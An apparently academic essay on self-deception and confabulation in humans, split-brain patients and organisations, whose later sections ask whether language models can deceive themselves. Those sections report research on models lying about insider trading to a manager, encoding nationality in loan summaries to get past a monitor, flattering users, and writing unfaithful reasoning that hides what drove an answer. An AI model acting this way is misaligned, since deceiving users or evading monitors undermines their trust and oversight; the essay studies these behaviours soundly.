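Unity of consciousness means having one field of awareness. If you smell coffee while you listen to the rain, a single subject has both experiences. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about how to interpret the evidence, calls this "subject unity". A system that contains more than one first-person perspective lacks it.

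Rational unity means that an agent's beliefs and aims correct one another. If you learn that the chemist's is shut, you drop your plan to go there.

Unity of authorship means that whatever produces an agent's account of its actions also produces the actions. For example, a woman says she moved to Leeds for a job, and the job is why she moved. She may be reporting a motive she already had, in which case her report is grounded. Or she may have made up her mind while talking to a friend, and then acted on what she said.

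An agent can have one of these kinds of unity without another. The teacher who forgot that his Thursday class had moved lacks rational unity, but he could correctly explain each thing he did. Ann may have perfectly consistent plans, but she lacks unity of authorship, because she thinks she is going to law school only to become a lawyer when she is going because she wants her parents' love. A married couple who run a farm can correct each other's beliefs and follow one plan without sharing a single experience.

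Hubbs (2008), in *The Rational Unity of the Self*, requires more than authorship in this sense. On his view, a person owns an action only if he judges it no worse than the alternatives and this judgement helps to cause it. A man who lights a cigarette while thinking he shouldn't doesn't own what he does, even if he admits that a craving made him do it. Hubbs may be right about autonomy, but the weaker standard is enough for deciding whether to trust what people say about themselves, because the smoker's account of himself is accurate.

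The theories of self-deception give up different kinds of unity:

| Theory | Unity of consciousness | Rational unity | Unity of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freud's censor | Kept | Lost between repressed wishes and conscious thought | Lost when a repressed wish moves the person |
| Sartre's bad faith | Kept | Weakened by a lax standard for some beliefs | Weakened, though the person herself does the evading |
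| Davidson's boundaries | Kept | Lost at the boundary | Weakened, since Carlos wouldn't mention his dread of failing |
| Pears's inner agents | Possibly lost | Lost | Lost to the scheming part |
| Deceiving a later self | Kept at any one time | Lost only across time | Lost only across time |
| Mele's biased belief | Kept | Weakened by bias | Kept for what the person believes, lost for why |
| Funkhouser and Fernández's error about oneself | Kept | Weakened | Lost, since the person avows one belief and acts on another |

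All of them undermine authorship at some point, but hardly any affect consciousness. Even Freud refused to treat the unconscious as a second consciousness. People whose consciousness may actually have split are therefore a useful comparison.

### The chicken and the shovel

The corpus callosum is a bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to relieve severe epilepsy. Afterwards, a picture shown to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. A picture shown to the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

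In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes the best-known experiment on such patients. He and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. The patient then chose related pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which matched the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow scene.

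Gazzaniga and LeDoux asked him why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. His left hemisphere had to supply the answer, but it had no information about the snow. According to a caption by Gazzaniga on a Planetary Society website, he said that the chicken matched the claw, and added that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed", rather than saying that he didn't know. Gazzaniga calls whatever produces these explanations the interpreter.

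The patient was confabulating. His answer was probably sincere, but it wasn't grounded in what had caused his choice. If the picture on his left had shown a coal cellar and his hand had still gone to the shovel, he would presumably have given the same explanation about chickens.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, TJ, whose mistake looks even more like denial. When the researchers put an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing. But when they touched a finger and asked her to show the place on the same hand, she was right 26 times out of 26. When she had to show it on the other hand, she was right 4 times out of 30, no better than guessing.

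These patients have a real partition, so they are a good test of theories that explain self-deception by dividing the mind. The partition leaves the speaker ignorant of something that another part of the brain has registered, and he invents a reason for what he can't explain. But he hasn't deceived himself, because he didn't care whether the picture showed snow, and the surgeon's cut blocked the picture regardless of what it showed.

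A self-deceiver's partition would have to be far more selective. Androvna knows a great deal about cancer and uses that knowledge every day at work, but she fails to see what it implies about her own case. To explain this by a partition, we would also need to explain why the partition blocks only the unwelcome conclusion. Her fear might explain that, but then fear would account for most of her self-deception, and it could account for much of it even in a mind with no partition.

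### How divided the patients are

According to de Haan and colleagues, these patients behave normally in company outside the laboratory and report feeling unchanged after the operation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a second, silent person has lived in the right hemisphere since then.

In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides of their view. The patients could still report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared, wherever it was in view. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness was not. A related 2017 review, whose main points Bownds (2017) reproduces, lists five classic signs of a split brain, including confabulation about what the left hand does. Each sign either also occurs in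 healthy adults or is missing in some patients.

A patient's hemispheres can seem more unified than they are, though. Gazzaniga once flashed "bow" to one of a patient's hemispheres and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. When the words were "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraper, not a tall building. Each hemisphere had controlled the hand in turn, so the words were combined only on the paper. Hemispheres may also pass information by cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a slight movement of the eyes or face that gives the other a clue.

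Bekir and colleagues think cross-cueing may explain Pinto's results. Their three patients with a fully severed corpus callosum mostly did well when a task stayed within one hemisphere and badly when information had to cross. But some of the tests had only three or four trials, and counting fingers at the edge of one's vision is harder than noticing a flash. A fourth patient still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum and, six years after surgery, showed no sign of division on any test. If such a small connection can be enough, self-deceivers with healthy brains are unlikely to have a partition of this kind.

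de Haan and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether these patients have one consciousness or two, or several that partly overlap. They suggest asking a patient to choose freely between four options and to show the choice by imagining something, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres' choices were unrelated, the patient would probably contain two agents.

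The man with the shovel lacks unity of authorship whether he contains two subjects or one. If there are two, one of them explained what the other did. If there is only one, information about the snow affected what his hand did, but he couldn't use it in his answer.

### Reasons that healthy people give

Most people look for explanations even when there is nothing to explain. Gazzaniga describes a test in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80 per cent of the time, in random order. People try to work out the sequence, and guess correctly only 68 per cent of the time. (Someone who guesses "top" at random on 80 per cent of trials will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the time.) Rats learn to choose the top every time and are right 80 per cent of the time.

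Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their most famous study, 52 shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who explain their own choices usually rely on common ideas about what makes people choose things, which for stockings would include quality but not position.

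The study doesn't show that all the shoppers made up their reasons. *Stranger than Fiction* imagines three shoppers. The position of the stockings makes them look brighter to Sylvia, who chooses them for their brightness and says so. She is wrong that they are brighter, but right about why she chose them. Roberto has no idea why he chose his pair, and invents a reason. Swati thinks the interviewer wants her to defend her choice, so she looks for something good about the stockings rather than trying to say what caused her to choose them. Only Roberto is clearly confabulating, and the results don't show how many shoppers were like him. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection was supposed to detect in this case.

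Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was also narrower than people often suppose. They doubted people's reports of why they think or feel something, but accepted that people know better than observers what they are attending to and feeling. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* argues that many sceptics forget this. Even reports of reasons may be more accurate than the stocking study suggests. In the experiments in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people were more accurate than observers at describing how they had chosen between options such as homes to rent. They may have done this partly by remembering earlier choices, and the observers were also fairly accurate.

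In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but had led to no continuing programme of experiments. They offer their own work on "choice blindness" as a remedy. In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

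People noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or about 26 per cent including those they later said they had suspected. In the other cases, they explained choices they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as explanations of real choices. We therefore can't use detail and confidence to tell which explanations are genuine. The similarity doesn't show that people also make up the reasons for their real choices, since a made-up explanation can resemble a true one.

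Johansson told the Society that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap and were too polite to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss such changes when experimenters take attention, engagement and social pressure into account. It is harder to rule out that people forgot their choice. Someone who can't remember which of two similar faces he picked may look at the one in his hand and say what he likes about it. He would be wrong about which face he chose, but he could still be right when he says "I like earrings".

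### Whether there was a motive

Shoppers and self-deceivers can both give sincere but false accounts of their reasons. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of psychological research, distinguishes motivated failures of self-knowledge from those that occur because people lack full access to their mental processes. By Hubbs's definition, a self-deceiver can't explain the cause of some belief or action *because* he has a motive for not being able to. Roberto can't explain his choice either, but he has no such motive.

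We can tell self-deception from confabulation by asking whether the person would have given a different account if the truth had been more welcome. Androvna would have recognised why she was losing weight if she had not been afraid of cancer, but the man with the shovel would still have talked about the chicken shed even if he had loved snow.

For a confabulation to count as self-deception, the person's motive must favour the false account over the true one. Wanting to have an answer isn't enough, since almost everyone who confabulates wants that. TJ is a borderline case. When she couldn't arrange some coloured blocks with her right hand, she said there was something wrong with her vision, and then copied five of six patterns with her left. We can't tell whether she preferred to blame her eyes or simply gave the first explanation she thought of, because she made only two attempts with her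 right hand.

Brown, the manager who regards herself as a champion of diversity and hires the white candidate every time, may confabulate a reason on each occasion. A single reason is weak evidence of a motive, but if all of them protect her opinion of herself, a motive is probably shaping them. This pattern isn't conclusive, because the reasons that come to mind most easily are often respectable ones, but it is better evidence than the sincerity of any one answer.

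### An organisation that misleads itself

Suppose a water company's chemist knows that the north reservoir contains too much lead. An engineer knows that the north reservoir now supplies a primary school, because she changed the pipes in March. The two have never spoken, and the press office announces that the school's water is safe. The company's own files show that the announcement is false, but nobody is lying.

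So far, the company is like the man with the shovel, because one part of it has information that the part that speaks lacks. This counts as self-deception only if a motive keeps the two parts from sharing it. Suppose the company once nearly lost its licence over a bad laboratory report, and managers then stopped inviting the chemist to their monthly meeting. They just find the meetings easier without her, and none of them has heard about the school. Now the company's ignorance has a motive, although no single manager has deceived himself about the school.

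The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of understanding such cases. "Students think tuition is too high" means only that most students think so. But the philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group can also believe something that few of its members believe, if they jointly commit to it as a body. A board might commit itself to whatever the chief executive recommends. The water company could be self-deceived only in this second way.

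Groups can be self-deceived in the first way too. If a woman with cancer overestimates her chances, a friend who shares her fears may come to share her false belief, and each will make the other surer of it. Both are then deceiving themselves. But the group can contribute only so much, because if it kept all the contrary evidence from its members, they would be misinformed rather than self-deceived.

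Trivers thinks NASA deceived itself before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. NASA had strong incentives to treat the O-rings, seals in the booster rockets, as safe. Its safety unit mishandled data suggesting the seals were unsafe at certain temperatures, and decision-makers were biased against colleagues who disagreed. Trivers compares the people running NASA to the conscious part of a mind.

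But if those people saw the data and explained it away, we can say that they deceived themselves without adding that NASA deceived itself too. The organisation belongs in the explanation only if its incentives and lines of reporting cause a distortion that no individual's bias explains, as they do in the water company.

Whether the water company is one agent or several depends on rational unity and authorship. It can't depend on unity of consciousness, because we have no reason to think a company has a field of awareness. If the company's departments usually correct one another and fail to do so only about lead, it has a good deal of rational unity, and we can reasonably call it one deceived agent. If they never correct one another, it is more like several agents that share a name. Authorship depends on whether the company acts on what it announces. Its announcement that the school's water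 is safe expresses what guides it if it budgets for next year on that assumption, but not if it quietly sends the school bottled water.

### Unity as something agents make

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks agents have to unify themselves. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she starts from the fact that a person has only one body to act with. You may want both to stay in bed and to catch the early train, but you can't do both, so you must settle the conflict. In doing so, you regard yourself as choosing between your desires for a reason, not as waiting to see which is stronger. Even if the two halves of your brain disagreed, they would have to reach some agreement, because neither could get anything done if they sent your limbs contrary orders.

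In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard adds that people become unified by acting on principles they can endorse as a whole, and that some actions unify them badly. She answers the objection that someone must already be a unified agent to do this by comparing agents to living things, which keep themselves in existence by what they do.

Her view helps to explain why people with split brains function so well outside the laboratory, where the two hemispheres have to act together in everyday life. It explains less about self-deception, because having one body forces Androvna to settle what to do at any given moment, but not what to believe. She can write a farewell letter at night and tell her colleagues in the morning that she is well.

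Carol Rovane, another American philosopher, argues in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) that an agent exists wherever a set of beliefs and aims comes with a commitment to rational unity, whether or not they belong to a single body. This commitment includes resolving contradictions and ranking aims, and people take it on for the sake of projects that require it. The couple with the farm might be one agent in running it and two agents in matters of religion, and one human being could in principle contain several. An agent can also live up to its commitment more or less fully.

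Rovane's view suggests an answer to Krstić, who objected that if one part of a person deceives another, she hasn't deceived herself. If a single commitment to rational unity covers both parts, she has deceived herself. Without that commitment, the conflict between them is no more irrational than a disagreement between strangers. Androvna would be embarrassed if a colleague put her letters next to her denials, and would try to reconcile them, so she seems to be committed to making her beliefs fit together.

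We could test the water company in a similar way, by telling its press office what the chemist and the engineer know. If the press office withdraws the announcement and the managers start inviting the chemist again, the company was one agent that had misled itself. If the press office replies that lead is the laboratory's responsibility, the company was probably never a single agent that could deceive itself.

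## Whether a language model can meet the conditions for self-deception

A language model is a computer program that continues text. A network of billions of numbers uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network to predict a vast amount of human writing. They then reward it for answers that people or automatic graders rate highly, which makes it behave like a helpful assistant. Many models also write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The network uses this reasoning as input when it generates the rest of the text.

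### Belief

A system can't believe something against the evidence unless it can have beliefs. Interpretationists say that a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has the belief and is fairly rational. Representationalists also require an internal state that carries the belief's content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a further condition from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, that the system must use this state, so a pattern that researchers can read but the system doesn't use isn't a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann say that a state can meet such standards to different degrees.

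The most direct evidence against stable beliefs comes from a guessing game. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers or ten things, then answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they asked the model for its secret in a copy of the conversation, so that the question wouldn't disturb the game. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, changed its answer on 43 per cent of turns with numbers and 23 per cent with things. The other models also changed their answers at least once in nearly every game.

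Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, replies that the models had no secret choice to forget. A model that has to choose silently and reply "DONE" has only that text to work from, and the text is the same whether the model later names 3 or 8, so it makes up a number when asked. When Shkolnikov wrote a particular choice into the text and labelled it secret, the models assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and the changes in their answers almost disappeared. So the game shows that models report choices they never made, which is a kind of confabulation, but it doesn't show that their beliefs are unstable.

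Another problem is that a few words can change what a model seems to believe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it stop. They think they had changed its belief, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. Other prompts produced something more like acting. When they cast Gemini as a Secret Service agent whom the President asks about a security breach, it lied fluently and added stage directions about its posture. After prompts like this, it nearly always went back to being Gemini when they told it to stop role-playing.

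If Gemini did come to believe that it was Qwen, it made an honest error, like the patient whose laboratory mixed up the samples. It has no memory of being made, so a plain statement in its instructions is about the best evidence it can get of which model it is. But the case shows how hard it is to establish that a model is contradicting its own belief. When a model says opposite things in two conversations, the second conversation may have changed what it believes.

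Within one situation, the best models are more consistent than this suggests. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three fields, such as patients who might have kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. Smolin and Wilder then estimated a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weak ones. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, likewise found that larger models' stated beliefs pass consistency checks more often.

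Smolin and Wilder also tried using two numbers for each case instead of one, and their predictions didn't detectably improve. This matters for the dual-belief requirement because predicting Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but won't open her teacher's email, might take one number for what she says and another for what she avoids. The models showed no sign of such a split, but nothing in the study gave them a reason to prefer one answer. A better test for self-deception would repeat the study with a conclusion that training had made attractive to the models.

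### Motive

Suppose Marta asks a model whether her plan for a café will make money. The model emphasizes the good location, does not mention the ruinous rent and tells her the plan is sound. When she presents the same figures as a rival's plan, it immediately points out the rent. Something other than the evidence is affecting its answers. Training is a likely cause, if developers rewarded answers that users liked.

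It is less clear that the model *wants* Marta's plan to be sound, or wants anything. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually work out what an animal believes by guessing what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its wants. We also can't assume that it wants whatever its training rewarded. Evolution favours animals that pass on their genes, but a fox looking for rabbits isn't trying to pass on its genes.

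There is some evidence of preferences inside models. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity in a network that tracks how much the model favours a task. In the ordinary assistant, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email. When the model takes on an "evil" character, the pattern becomes strong for the fraudulent email. This looks like a preference about what to do, rather than a wish that something be true.

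One way to tell a desire from a habit is to see whether an animal or model tries something else when its usual behaviour stops working. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably only learned that whining opens doors. We could test Marta's model in a similar way by having her tell it that she will be happiest if it finds every flaw in her plan. A model with something like a desire to please her would start looking for flaws, whereas one with only a habit of praising users would keep praising the plan.

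On some accounts, even a habit might be enough of a motive. Johnston compared the process behind self-deception to a plant turning towards the light, and plants have no desires. Mele's conditions are stricter because they include both a motive and the reflective reasoning that the hungry cat lacked. A model that lists the arguments for and against Marta's café before it answers comes closer to such reasoning than the cat does, provided the written reasoning affects the answer.

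### Intention

To explain what would count as evidence of an intention to deceive, Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information and the other whether it admits this. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and won't admit it, although nothing in the machine aims to mislead anyone.

A model's false answer can have similarly innocent causes. The program picks words partly at random, so it may pick a false answer even when the network gave the true one a higher probability. The network may also give the false answer a higher probability by mistake. To show an aim to deceive, a researcher has to show that the model favours the falsehood because it will mislead the listener.

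The most useful of Shkolnikov's experiments therefore varies what the listener knows. A model plays Alpha, a trading system that has acted on an illegal tip, and Alpha's manager Amy asks whether it had inside information. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial can't fool her. In the other she knows only what Alpha reports. When Amy didn't know about the tip, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in the other. But these differences fell to 8 points and 1 point when Shkolnikov phrased the question negatively.

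This is fairly good evidence that the listener's ignorance made the models more inclined to deceive. It doesn't show that they had a deceptive aim of their own, since their role could have prompted one. Telling Alpha to maximise returns made it more inclined to conceal the tip even when concealment would lose money, so the model wasn't simply pursuing the goal it had received. Spelling out the tactic of concealment, rather than just giving Alpha a reason for it, raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in one model and 24 in the other.

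Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, claim to have measured deceptive intention in models that weren't asked to deceive. They gave 16 models puzzles about who could contact whom, looked for errors that leaned in one direction, and compared the answers with later answers to easier questions. Shkolnikov objects that the errors could come from limited ability, and that an easier question shows only what the model favours once that question has been asked. This seems right, since a student who gets a long sum wrong and a short one right usually hasn't lied about the long one.

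Shkolnikov's requirement that the aim originate in the model is harder to accept. Androvna didn't invent her fear of death, but it is still hers. A fairer test would be whether the model's aim persists when its instructions change.

Models can prepare for what they will do later. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which the model Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line and influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". This works rather like an intention, but an intention to give oneself a false belief is far more complicated.

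It would also run into the dynamic paradox. If a model wrote "I'll persuade myself that the rent is fine" in its chain of thought, it would reread that sentence at every later step. The plan could work better if it were spread over time, as it did for the official with the forged diary. Suppose a model on a long task has to clear its memory periodically, keeping only its own notes. It could write that Marta's rent is reasonable, lose the original figures, and later trust the note.

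Shkolnikov's test adapts well to this case because the model at a later stage takes the listener's place. If the model slants its notes only when it won't see the original figures again, it does so partly because this will mislead its later self. If it slants them just as much when it will still have the figures, it is merely biased.

### Which thing would be deceived

Smith and colleagues describe a model, from a study by Farquhar and others, that learned to assess loan applications. One copy summarised each application, and a second copy read the summary and made the decision. The training rewarded them for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The first copy learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. The second copy may have learned to read criticism as a code for nationality, in which case only the monitor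 was fooled. But if it took the descriptions at face value and came to believe that good applicants were bad risks, whether this was self-deception depends on whether we count the two copies as one.

If the network is the believer, it both wrote the misleading summary and believed it. But a trained network is a poor candidate for a believer. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher David Chalmers objects that it is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. If it doesn't change during a conversation, it can't come to believe anything in one, so only further training could lead it into self-deception.

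In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that the thing we talk to is a thread of conversation, which can pass from one computer to another. On this view, the two copies that handled the loans were separate believers, and one misled the other in an ordinary way. Marta's model is a better case for self-deception, because it read the rent and reached its conclusion in one conversation.

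The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) report in *What's it like to be a chat?* that he compares a conversation to seeing a different doctor at each appointment, with only the notes to connect them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than notes connects the steps, because at each step the network draws on what it worked out earlier, as it did with "rabbit". A different model that took over halfway through the line would have the words so far but not the plan, and might end on "habit". They therefore prefer to count a change of model as a change from one mind to another, and think that a conversation on one model has a better claim to be a single believer.

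Even so, such a believer is partly a product of chance. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each beginning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the beginnings. So if Marta asked about her plan in two separate conversations, the model might reason its way to supporting it in one and rejecting it in the other, and we couldn't call this one believer in conflict with itself.

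The character a model plays is another candidate for self-deception. Training makes the helpful assistant the model's usual character, and Beckmann and Butlin think a stable character might be a mind in its own right, either within one conversation or across many. They report that even the pattern by which a network marks statements as true or false shifts with the character it is playing. But if the network registers the truth while its character sincerely denies it, the network is something like Jane Austen, who knew the truth about Emma Woodhouse while writing about Emma deceiving herself. For the character to deceive itself, the evidence and the motive must belong to the character and not only to the network.

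Keeling and Street argue that the user and the model create the character together, as two players do in Dungeons and Dragons, which would place part of the character's mind outside the computer. If they are right, Marta helps to produce the belief that her café will succeed, much as a friend who shares a patient's fears may strengthen the patient's false hopes. Marta's wishes could then supply the motive that the model lacks.

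Finally, the written reasoning may differ from the computation beneath it. The text might give the location as the deciding factor when it was the user's hopes. The text itself cannot be deceived because, like the official's diary, it has no beliefs. But a language model reads its own reasoning and can believe it, so it could mislead itself, as the man with the shovel might if he heard his own remark about the chicken shed and went to clean it out.

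### The verdict under each account

| Account | What a model would need | Whether a model meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional self-deception | An aim of giving itself a false belief, and a way of not noticing the aim | No good evidence so far. The likeliest route is through notes to a later self |
| A divided mind with both beliefs | Two conflicting beliefs in one believer, with the true one helping to produce the false one | Possible, but Smolin and Wilder's capable models needed only one degree of belief |
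| Error about one's own beliefs | A belief that guides what it does, and a false belief about that belief | Possible only if it has beliefs about its own states |
| Motivated bias | A motive that distorts its treatment of evidence and so produces a false belief | The easiest to meet, if a disposition from training counts as a motive |
| Bad faith | Consciousness of its own evasion | Unknown |

A language model can most easily satisfy the accounts that model self-deception least closely on deceiving others. Marta's model could meet most of Mele's conditions without planning to deceive itself, holding a hidden belief or containing a second agent. The remaining doubt is whether it believes what it tells her. If it would bet against her café a moment later, it didn't believe what it said and was flattering her rather than deceiving itself.

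It is harder to establish that a model is wrong about itself. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), models choosing between two of their own answers, one deceptive and one honest, mostly said they would give the honest one. They may have been wrong about themselves, or they may just have picked the answer an assistant ought to give.

On Sartre's account, bad faith requires a consciousness that is aware of evading the truth. Biased behaviour cannot establish that a model has one, and what the model says about itself is no guide either. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that a model nearly always said it was conscious when internal patterns linked to deception and role-play were weakened, and mostly denied it when they were strengthened. This does not establish that the denials are lies, because the patterns may also do other things,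 and a model that has stopped role-playing can still repeat what people write about themselves.

Even a conscious model might be unable to be in bad faith. Beckmann and Butlin report Birch's view that the only plausible conscious subjects when a language model runs are the physical machines and the single steps that each produce one word. A single step ends too soon to adopt a low standard of evidence and keep to it. The physical machine lasts longer, but it may handle several people's conversations at once.

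### The case for refusing the vocabulary

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, "your plan is sound" isn't an avowal when a model produces it, and can't be sincere or insincere. A model's ability to prepare a rhyme doesn't refute them, since a system can prepare to produce a word without meaning anything by it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, instead ask whether models have inner representations and are disposed to act on them. On that approach, we can ask whether a model believes something without first settling whether its words have meaning.

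Another reason to avoid the word "self-deception" is practical: it suggests that the model knows the truth and is to blame for hiding it. Engineers might then search for hidden knowledge of Marta's rent when the rent never had any weight in the network's computation. Smith and colleagues mention the option of dropping mental language and measuring only behaviour. We could then say only that the model rates a plan more highly when the user owns it.

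But then we would lose a useful distinction. If the network estimates the café's chances correctly and something later overrides that estimate, engineers might be able to recover it. If the bias affected the estimate itself, there is no correct estimate to recover, and they would have to change how the model weighs evidence. Williams and colleagues argue similarly that researchers can hope to detect lying from a model's inner states only if the definition of lying refers to such states.

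Chalmers compromises by using the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leave open whether a model has real beliefs and desires. The term "motivated reasoning" is also acceptable if it means only that something other than the evidence steers the reasoning. We can test for that by changing the name on Marta's plan and checking whether the model's answer changes. To call the result self-deception, we would also have to show that the model believes its answer, that it has something worth calling a motive, and that the belief and the motive belong to the same believer.

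## Rationalisation in the written reasoning of language models

Suppose Marta's model writes a page of reasoning before telling her that her café plan is sound. It praises the location and the lunchtime trade but doesn't mention that the plan is hers, even though it would have rejected the same plan from a rival. Researchers call reasoning like this unfaithful. A faithful chain of thought states what produced the answer, so it is one kind of grounded report.

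### What faithfulness requires

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list four conditions for faithfulness. Their example is a model calculating the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. It finds that the third side is 13 and adds the three sides to get 30.

- Each step must be relevant. If the model would reach the same answer after someone replaced a step with its opposite, that step did no work.
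- The answer must depend on the steps. Suppose the prompt falsely states that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32, and the model answers 32 without mentioning the statement. The steps it wrote down are not where its answer came from.
- The reasoning must be complete, in that it mentions every important cause of the answer. It needn't describe every calculation in the network.
- The reasoning must be sound.

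The last condition is doubtful, and Barez and colleagues admit that it isn't strict, because a model can reason badly. A juror who says he convicted a man because the man had shifty eyes may be faithfully describing his own bad reasoning.

Unfaithful reasoning isn't always dishonest either. There are at least four possible explanations of what Marta's model wrote:

| Explanation | What happened | What would support it |
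|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The location did help to produce the answer, but the text leaves out that her owning the plan helped too | The answer changes if someone removes the reasoning |
| Motivated bias | Something like a wish to please her made the model give the location too much weight | The arguments change sides when the favoured conclusion does |
| Confabulation | The model supplied reasons that sound right but had little to do with the answer | The account is false even when nothing favours it over the truth |
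| Lying | The model registered that her ownership decided the matter, and left it out to mislead her | The omission depends on whether she would be misled |

More than one of these can be true at once. A biased reasoner, for example, usually leaves out his bias.

### Unmentioned hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint about the answer. If the answer switches to the hinted one, the hint presumably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The model's score is

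acknowledged switches / all switches to the hinted answer

So if 200 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of them, the score is 25 per cent.

According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and others arranged prompts in 2023 so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that option even when it was wrong, and justified it in detail without mentioning the pattern. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

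In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen's team used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 per cent of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent.

Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download. Their scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that models have improved since 2025, because the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 switched answers by three methods. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, also gives some evidence of a move in the other direction, reporting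 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

The test has weaknesses. A model that is unsure of a question with four options may change its answer at random, and it will then pick the hinted option one time in three. In those cases, reasoning that credited the hint would be false. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter version, with open-ended questions that the model gets right without help and hints that suggest wrong answers.

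A hint can also be good evidence. If an expert says that the answer is A, that is a reason to answer A, so a model that switches to A may not be biased, though it is still at fault for not mentioning the hint in its reasoning.

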